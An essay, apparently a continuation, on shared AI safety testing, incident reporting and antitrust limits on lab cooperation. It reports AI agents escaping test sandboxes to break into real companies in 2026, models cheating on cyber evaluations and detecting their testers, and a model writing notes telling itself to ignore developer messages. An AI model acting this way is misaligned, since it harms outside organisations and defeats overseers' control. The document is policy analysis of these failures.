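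In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models matched or slightly outperformed o3 at keeping a password secret when prompts tried to trick them into revealing it. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting other attempts to bypass their safeguards, and they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on a test of factual accuracy. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

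OpenAI published results that favoured its rival as well as results that favoured itself, so the exercise wasn't just marketing. But the scores are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. OpenAI's staff had developed one set of attacks against its own models and replayed them on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. On another set, an automatic grader made mistakes, and Claude matched o3 once OpenAI corrected for them. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and thought more standardisation would make such exercises easier.

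It isn't clear that the exercise changed much. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. It reported that GPT-5, launched earlier that month, did better on several of those problems, but didn't credit the exercise with the improvement.

Neither company had to take much risk. The models were already on sale, so the tests exposed no unreleased product. The tests also measured how the models tended to behave, not their dangerous capabilities. If the companies had used real questions about pathogens, each would have sent its most hazardous test items to a competitor's servers.

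### CAISI's tests and its troubles

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and part of the US standards agency NIST, has gone much further. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. That May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

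This lets CAISI keep its test questions secret from the labs, and no lab has to show an unreleased model to a competitor. The developer and the government see the results, but competitors normally don't.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. But CAISI can't stop a release. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's duties, so more money alone might not give it the authority to do its job.

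CAISI is short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP has suggested that Congress raise CAISI's budget and create a foundation that could bring in outside funds.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Raman would take over, but in November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The Trump administration had meanwhile renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

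CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, which is the worst development for a shared testing scheme. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to White House officials about reports that someone had ordered it to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might lead officials to alter or mute findings. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

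Both may be right. But to learn whether a rival's model had passed, a lab would have to rely on an agency that publishes nothing, and a foreign lab would have little reason to trust an agency that answers to the White House.

### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published an overview of two years of testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* added that safeguards were improving and that the institute was working with companies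 to strengthen them.

The institute also publishes results for named models. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It has run joint tests with its American counterpart since 2024, when they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it worse at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

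These tests have become hard to run well. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent inside a closed test environment had worked out which organisation was testing it and identified one of the operators. A model that knows who is testing it might behave differently. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what a model did as well as count the tasks it completed.

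A more serious failure came later in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened its security. If a well-funded government tester can lose control of a test, a new industry body could too, so its members would need to agree beforehand who pays for any damage.

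### From test practice to standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that people were unclear about what "standards" meant. It proposed that government AI safety institutes help write them. These institutes had technical experts, a mandate to work with other countries, and enough standing to bring companies together. Roberts and Ziosi later wanted such institutes to handle technical details that change too fast for ISO.

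Government institutes have done part of this. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024 so that others can run tests in the same way. An international network of these institutes has compared methods and run joint tests. It met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice. In October 2026, the UK institute published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need.

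In the United States, NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to write early drafts that standards bodies could take over. One draft concerns testing and evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum sent comments on its outline that September. This is probably the closest match to what the 2024 paper described.

So far, though, the institutes have mostly produced guidance, tools and lists of open questions. They don't appear to have produced a common standard for dangerous-capability evaluations, and in August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that none existed. A common standard is less likely now that CAISI has stopped publishing. A technical committee needs to see how a test performed before recommending it, and CAISI can't easily supply that evidence without publishing.

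The 2024 paper was right about the institutes' expertise. The idea that they can anchor a long standards project is harder to defend, because one of the two most important institutes had three directors or acting directors in a single year.

### Splitting the test between several hosts

No single body is good at every stage, so labs could divide the work among several. A consortium would publish the method, a custodian would hold the questions, and an accredited tester would run them. The other members would see only a pass, a fail or a broad band.

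Suppose a lab wants to release a model that may know a lot about biology. The consortium's published method would describe the threat in general terms and specify how to write questions, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and how to grade answers. The custodian would pay biologists with no ties to the members to write 600 questions and would pick 200 at random for each test.

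The tester would receive those 200 questions without the answer key. The lab would give the tester a version of the model with few safeguards, plus notes on how to get the best performance. The tester would run the model on its own computers, cut off from the internet, and send the responses to the custodian for grading. The lab would never see the questions, and the custodian would never hold the model. Although the tester would never hold the answer key, it would see the model's responses.

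The lab may refuse to let its model leave the lab's computers, since a thief could copy it. The tester would then have to work inside the lab, on machines that record nothing the lab can read, and someone independent would have to check those machines. This arrangement is one of the hardest parts of the design, because for the most hazardous questions, a written promise not to look at them wouldn't be enough.

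Random error also limits the precision of the result. Suppose a model passes if it answers fewer than 60% of the 200 questions correctly. The margin of error on a score near 60% would be about seven percentage points either way. A model that would average 62% in the long run should fail, but it would pass about a quarter of the time by luck. If the lab could submit five slightly different versions with independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be about 77%.

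Before the test starts, the lab should therefore have to name the version it plans to release, and the custodian should count every attempt. It would also help to set a middle band around the threshold and give more questions to any model that scores within it. But even 800 questions would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and each extra question is expensive to write and has to be kept secret.

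Reporting only a band hides a good deal from competitors, but they can still infer from a fail on an unreleased model that the lab has built something unusually capable. The custodian could inform the lab and the government at once and wait until the release to tell other members. That would protect the lab's commercial secret, but it would give the other members no chance to object before the release.

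The lab would need more than a band to fix a problem, so it could also learn which broad areas the model did well in, such as planning or laboratory troubleshooting, without seeing any questions. The public could see the same band as the members, since the Frontier Model Forum already recommends publishing general risk levels in most cases.

Standards bodies have rules for some of this:

| Part of the design | What existing rules can supply |
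|---|---|
| Published method | Nearly everything: drafting, objections, appeals, free patent licences and dated versions |
| Threshold | A way to vote on one, but often too slowly, and outvoted labs could ignore it |
| Secret questions | Very little, because the rules assume that members can read what the body adopts |
| Tester | General rules on competence and confidentiality in ISO/IEC 17025, but accreditation for AI testers is at an early stage |
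| Model access | Nothing that obliges a member to hand over a model |
| Results | Control of the test's name, which can stop a lab from advertising a false pass |
| Response to a fail | Nothing that delays a release |

A consortium such as MLCommons, which has already run a test with hidden prompts, could probably take responsibility for the test method. The custodian of the tests would need to be a separate legal entity with its own security rules. The labs would have to agree by contract on model access and the consequences of failing a test, or a government would have to impose those terms.

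CAISI and the UK institute are the most experienced candidates to run the tests, especially where the questions are classified, but the scheme shouldn't depend on either one. If the consortium accredited several testers, testing could continue even if one lost its funding or its freedom to report. The consortium could also occasionally have two of them test the same model to check whether their results agree.

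## Hosting shared incident data

Incident data can reveal dangers no tester thought to check for. Since 2025, the labs have been able to share some of this information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026, AI models from several of its members broke into other organisations' computers, and other labs would have benefited from an early warning.

### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

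Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It has the same US tax status as a trade association but doesn't lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Executive director Chris Meserole leads it under a board of representatives from the member companies, and membership fees fund its work.

The founders originally planned to have outside advisers as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* promised an advisory board, and an earlier version of the mission page also mentioned one, but the current page describes only the members' board. The companies with incidents to report therefore govern and fund the body that would receive the reports.

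The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They must also publish guidelines for evaluating risks, have safety reviews that can delay a release, and fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify while slightly behind the leaders. Even so, the Forum had only six members in May 2026, and neither xAI nor any Chinese lab was among them.

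### What members agreed to share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent a year working out its scope and legal protections with their experts and lawyers. Before the agreement, the Forum had informally helped alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on misuse, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

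The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

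Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing discovery to itself. Only members receive the information, and the Frontier Model Forum hasn't explained publicly whether every report goes to all six members or whether the sender can choose the recipients. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine categories of permitted use, including creating training data to fix a known safety gap.

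By February 2026 members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, and in May it was also exploring how to share with governments.

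In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no examples and no figures for how many reports members had sent or how quickly. The arrangement has six members, so one that took information without sharing any would noticeably weaken it, and outsiders cannot check whether this is happening.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

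According to the Forum's May brief, people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a user tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack. The lab's engineers block the trick and work out what damage it did, which is incident response. If the event meets a legal definition, the lab has to notify a government authority, which is incident reporting. The lab may also describe the trick to other labs so that they can protect their own models, which is information sharing.

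Responding to incidents, reporting them and sharing information about them happen on different timescales. Engineers have to respond immediately, often before they know what went wrong. A formal report can wait until the lab understands more, and the Forum warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Labs can share information continuously, including about near misses that no law requires them to report.

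The Forum also wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and to consult the companies that would have to report them. A regulator that received thousands of trivial reports might miss a serious one, but the Forum's members also have an interest in narrow definitions because they would have to comply with any reporting law.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records and paused its cyber evaluations (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

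The disclosures came out over the next two months:

- **30 July:** Anthropic published the three cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The earliest dated from April. Two of the organisations hadn't known about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).
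- **5 August:** Meta revealed that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.
- **9 September:** Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).
- **18 September:** Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, as reported in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had the story first, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

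The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular, a security company the labs had hired to test their models' hacking skills. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, but some of the machines had internet access by mistake. In at least one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. A spokesperson for Irregular said Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

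No public record shows that any of these labs warned the others through the Frontier Model Forum or another shared channel. They may have done so privately, since the Forum keeps its exchanges confidential. The only warnings on record were public. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

An earlier warning would have required someone to notice the problem. If Anthropic had spotted the January break-in at the time, Irregular's other clients could have checked their tests before Gemini's in May. But Anthropic's first search also missed that case. Staff found the relevant records only in August, while collecting material for an independent review by METR, and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. OpenAI had a similar problem with detection. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster,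 2026) reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

A shared channel could have been more useful from 23 July, when Anthropic found the first signs of trouble. A host that knew which labs used Irregular could have contacted all of them that day. Irregular could have contacted them itself, and perhaps it did. Still, Google didn't publicly confirm its own case until seven weeks after Anthropic's first report, and the public doesn't know when Google discovered it.

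The Forum's agreement also may not have covered the problem. A badly configured test environment isn't a flaw in a model, although a model that uses it to break into a company may have a capability of concern. A cautious lawyer could easily have advised a lab to wait.

### A common form for incidents

The companies didn't agree on what kind of event they were describing. Google said it didn't consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing goals or methods its developers didn't intend. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security matter and later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it (*The Hugging Face incident and other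 third-party impact from misaligned models*).

Some of these differences may reflect real differences in what the models did, but counting misalignment incidents from the companies' own labels would give a misleading total. A common form could separate the facts from the company's explanation, which the company could add later and revise. The facts would include whether the model had permission to use the internet, whether it had reason to think its target was real, what it did next, and who noticed.

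OpenAI took a step toward sharing incident data on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six incident reports. Any employee can flag a possible case. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI aims to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

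Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other labs, standards bodies and regulators. A standards body could publish a reporting form based on those criteria. Getting companies to fill it in honestly is harder, and the aviation industry has 50 years of experience with that problem.

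### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

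The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the reports began going to NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read a report and can phone the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. They also publish a searchable database and a monthly newsletter of lessons, so people can see that somebody read their reports.

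The initial lack of anonymity is useful because it lets NASA ask a pilot what the controller said or whether the runway lights were on, which would be impossible in a completely anonymous system. NASA keeps the pilot's identity only until it has clarified the report.

Reporting also benefits the person who files. The FAA can't use a report to NASA as evidence against them unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days and they have had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record. A pilot who has drifted off course and isn't sure whether anyone noticed therefore has a good reason to report it.

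The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected over two million since 1976. These figures show that people trust it, but they don't measure how often a particular mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots have heard of the programme.

US airlines deal with part of this problem by pooling data. Since 2007 they and the FAA have run a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. More than 40 airlines, which operate nearly all US airline flights, contribute staff reports and data from the recorders on routine flights. The recorders capture unstable landings and other problems whether or not the crew reports them. An airline can compare its rate of these problems with the industry's but can't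 look up a named competitor's.

AI labs could do something similar with their logs. Each might scan its test runs by an agreed method and tell a custodian how many times per million runs a model had reached the internet without permission. The custodian would send back the average for all the labs. With only six contributors, a lab might guess whose figures had raised the average, but it would learn little about how that competitor's models worked.

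Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board later counted over 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other near the airport. The warning signs were in the records, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route. A host for AI incident data would need someone whose job is to spot patterns and keep pressing the labs until they fix the underlying problems.

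AI also has no equivalent of a pilot's licence, and removing names from reports would do little to disguise one lab among six. A host might do better to accept reports from individual engineers, who could describe a failure without first persuading their employer's lawyers. These engineers would need protection from dismissal. California's whistleblower rules cover disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, so an engineer who wrote to a private host might not qualify.

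### Why banks share information about attacks

Competing companies, including banks, share information about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to create them, and the financial sector opened its centre the next year. That centre now has about 5,000 member firms around the world.

A member bank might send in the address of a server that criminals are using to steal passwords. The centre's analysts check the information, remove the bank's name if the bank wants, and send out a warning that other banks can load into their security systems. Members use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees the information.

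A bank can usually report an attack without admitting fault, and describing the attacker's server reveals nothing about the bank's products. Banks also benefit from each other's security, since a successful attack on one can make customers nervous about all of them. Member banks pay fees and get daily warnings, which give them a reason to stay even in months when they have nothing to report.

Getting companies to contribute is harder than getting them to join. The US government runs an automated exchange of technical warning signs, such as the addresses of malicious servers, and many participants have received data without sending any. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of warning signs shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sending them. A pool with six labs would be at least as vulnerable to losing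 one contributor.

Legal protection also matters. A 2015 US law shields companies from lawsuits over sharing this kind of technical information if they follow its rules, and exempts what they send to the government from freedom-of-information requests. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, then renewed it temporarily. Companies can't build a permanent system on this protection because it might lapse again before the next budget deal.

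The Frontier Model Forum's agreement looks more like the systems banks use to warn each other of threats than NASA's system for pilots to report their own mistakes. It suits jailbreaks and attempts to steal a model, because an outsider is to blame and may try another lab next. The labs' own models and testing arrangements were at fault in the 2026 break-ins, so the agreement is poorly suited to incidents of that kind. The material that the Forum has described its members sharing is mostly about outside threats, as one would expect from their incentives. For their own failures, labs need something closer to NASA's system, with a host they don't control and some protection for those who report.

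### Legal duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, as Brookings explains. If there is an imminent danger to life, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

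The law's definition of an incident is narrow. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers a loss of control that hurts someone and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is covered if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

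The 2026 break-ins injured nobody, so they probably didn't meet this definition. One of the cases OpenAI published in September comes closer. An unreleased model had written 27 summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore developer messages. Whether OpenAI had to report this would depend on how much the behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI itself would be the first to judge.

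Under the EU's AI Act, frontier labs have to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines, which depend on the harm. Labs that signed it must follow up at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta, which didn't sign the code, has only the Act's general wording to follow.

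| Channel | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other members | None published; voluntary |
| NASA's aviation system | NASA, which removes names before passing lessons on | Ten days to qualify for the penalty waiver; voluntary |
| Financial-sector ISAC | Other members, within limits the sender sets | None; voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework | The public | Six or 12 business days, longer for complex cases; voluntary |
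| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU's five-day category might cover a model that breaks into another company's systems, depending on how the AI Office interprets it. But neither California's deadlines nor the EU's would have exposed Anthropic's January case any sooner, because both sets of deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of the incident.

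California's law also does little to warn other labs. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other parts of government. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The summaries should help legislators see trends, but a jailbreak would be long out of date by the time it appeared in one. In the law's findings, reprinted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators described incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment. The 2026 break-ins, however, happened during testing, and some involved models that the public couldn't use.

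### Does a duty to report dry up voluntary sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks reporting rules can discourage labs from sharing incident data. If telling other labs about a problem also obliges a company to tell a regulator, the company has a reason to tell nobody. Receiving information could be risky too. A lab that reads a competitor's warning may search its own logs, find the same failure and have to report it within days, so its lawyers might prefer that it not search.

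But a duty to report can also make voluntary sharing easier. A lab that must tell the authorities about a serious failure anyway has less to lose by telling its competitors, and it will need better records and monitoring to meet the reporting deadline. Airlines have long had to report accidents to the government, while NASA collects voluntary reports about less serious events. Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their regulators of serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and the financial sector's sharing centre is still thriving.

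Denmark offers some of the best evidence. In 2001 it passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the system began and 980 in its first year. The duty and the protection began together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The protection probably mattered more, because a controller who is the only person to notice a near miss can ignore the duty to report it with little risk.

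A regulator would struggle to discover that a model had misbehaved in one of millions of internal test runs, so a reporting duty backed only by fines might lead labs to look less carefully. A law could counter this by requiring labs to search their logs by a set method and by penalizing them more harshly for not searching than for misbehavior they found and reported.

It could also stop regulators from using a report to the shared host as evidence against the lab that sent it, as US rules do for pilots. Regulators could still demand the underlying facts from the lab, so a company couldn't hide a serious incident by reporting it to the host first. In return, regulators could remove the names from reports required by SB 53 or the EU rules and pass technical warnings to the host within days, adding to what labs share voluntarily.

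The Forum could continue to handle jailbreaks and outside threats, but data on the labs' own failures needs a more independent host. CAISI has no power to punish labs, an advantage NASA also had, but its recent instability and silence make it a risky choice. METR has signed an agreement with Anthropic to review its incidents, and a non-profit like it could build on that experience. It would need funding that no single lab could withdraw, since a host that depended on the labs' goodwill might hesitate to press them about unfixed problems.

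## What antitrust law lets rival labs agree and disclose

Labs that share information about their products through an independent host would still be competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other and agree on. Those limits depend mostly on what the labs agree to, and much less on whether they do so inside a standards body.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost every contract, so courts sort agreements into two groups. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are illegal "per se", meaning judges won't hear a justification, because such agreements so rarely do any good. Courts assess nearly all others under the "rule of reason". The party suing must first show that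 the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer with benefits to competition, such as a better product, and the other side can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

Labs would much prefer the second test, because it is expensive for plaintiffs and they usually lose. A plaintiff who wins a damages case under either test can normally collect three times their losses.

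Rival labs can't count on public safety to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a lab might have to litigate for years to find out.

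### Four agreements in order of risk

Suppose several labs worry that their next models could help someone make a biological weapon. They could agree on a test method, exchange results, promise not to release a model that fails, or agree to slow development. Each successive option leaves fewer decisions to the individual labs, and the last two directly reduce what customers can buy.

**Agreeing on a test method** carries the least antitrust risk, since every AI lab can still sell whatever it likes. The closest precedent is a 2018 lawsuit over the testing of antivirus software. NSS Labs, a testing laboratory, sued three security software vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a group of vendors and testers to which it belonged. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, AMTSO's draft standard required testers to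 tell vendors in advance how they would test the products. NSS compared this to giving out the answers before the test, and alleged that the vendors were boycotting it.

A federal judge dismissed the claims against AMTSO in August 2019. According to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, the judge found that the organisation's members had only voted to adopt a voluntary standard that NSS was free to ignore. NSS could have amended its complaint but dropped the case that December.

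The ruling is reassuring for labs that want to write a test method, but it depends heavily on the standard being voluntary. The judge accepted that a standards body could be liable if it coerced people. For a body of AI labs, the penalties that would make members take a costly test seriously would therefore also weaken its best legal defence.

**Exchanging test results** is riskier when the results describe unreleased products. If one lab learns that its rival's next model is weak and won't be ready until autumn, it can delay its own launch or raise its prices without much fear of losing customers. This harms competition even if neither lab has promised anything. Courts generally judge such exchanges by their effects, considering how recent and detailed the information is and whether it identifies particular companies.

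A custodian that reported only a pass, a fail or a broad band would reduce both this risk and the risk of leaks. It could also leave out prices and launch dates, since nobody needs them to judge whether a model is dangerous. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

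Labs start to risk outright condemnation when they **agree not to release a model that fails**. A lab that withholds a model on its own breaks no rule, because section 1 applies only to agreements. But if three labs promise each other to withhold failing models, they have agreed to limit output.

Whether antitrust law lets labs coordinate a pause depends heavily on how they arrange it. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decided for itself whether to pause, the scheme would raise little legal concern but might achieve little. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Labs could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the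 pauses. That would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.

The labs could reply that they had only adopted a product-safety standard, which courts normally weigh under the rule of reason. This argument has merit, especially if the test is objective and the pause is short. But a company can usually still sell a product that fails an ordinary voluntary standard. As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

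**Agreeing to slow development** is riskier still, because the labs couldn't point to a particular model that had failed a test. They would be promising to offer customers less than they could, and to offer it later. A court could well condemn that without considering the benefits.

According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), a suit reported on 21 September accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. Executives who separately tell the public that AI is moving too fast haven't necessarily agreed to anything, but a record of private meetings on the subject would help the plaintiffs.

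### What the law gives research ventures and standards bodies

In 1984 Congress passed a law to reassure companies that wanted to do research together but feared antitrust suits. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards bodies in 2004.

The law offers two main protections. First, courts must judge the conduct it covers by whether it is reasonable, and can't treat it as illegal per se. Second, if the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a plaintiff who later wins can collect only actual losses rather than triple that amount. If customers had lost $200 million, for example, the defendants would owe $200 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $600 million plus costs.

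The U.S. *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* gives a standards body 90 days from the start of its work to file a notice with the federal antitrust agencies. The notice includes the body's name and address and documents showing the nature and scope of the work. The agencies then publish a general description, but they don't approve anything and can still sue. The body can file again if its work changes significantly.

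A standards body qualifies for the protection only if its procedures provide openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, much as *Circular No. A-119* requires. The protection covers writing and updating a voluntary standard and using it in conformity assessment, so a qualifying body could probably write a test and also check models against an agreed limit. It would lose the protection if it helped competitors fix prices, divide the market, or exchange sales and marketing information that the standard didn't require.

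The 2004 Act protects the standards body but expressly leaves the liability of participating companies unchanged. If two labs used a committee to shut out a rival, the standards body might owe only actual damages, while the labs might owe triple that amount. Congress reasoned that standards bodies don't profit from antitrust violations and have little money to defend themselves, and neither reason applies to Google. Another part of the same legislation toughened criminal penalties, raising the maximum prison term for antitrust crimes from three years to ten.

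Labs that want protection for themselves would have to use the older joint-venture provisions. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative Research* chapter defines a joint venture broadly enough to include experiments, testing, and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". A signed agreement to run shared dangerous-capability evaluations would probably fit. It could also cover the exchange of results, as long as any production or marketing information the labs shared was reasonably required for the venture.

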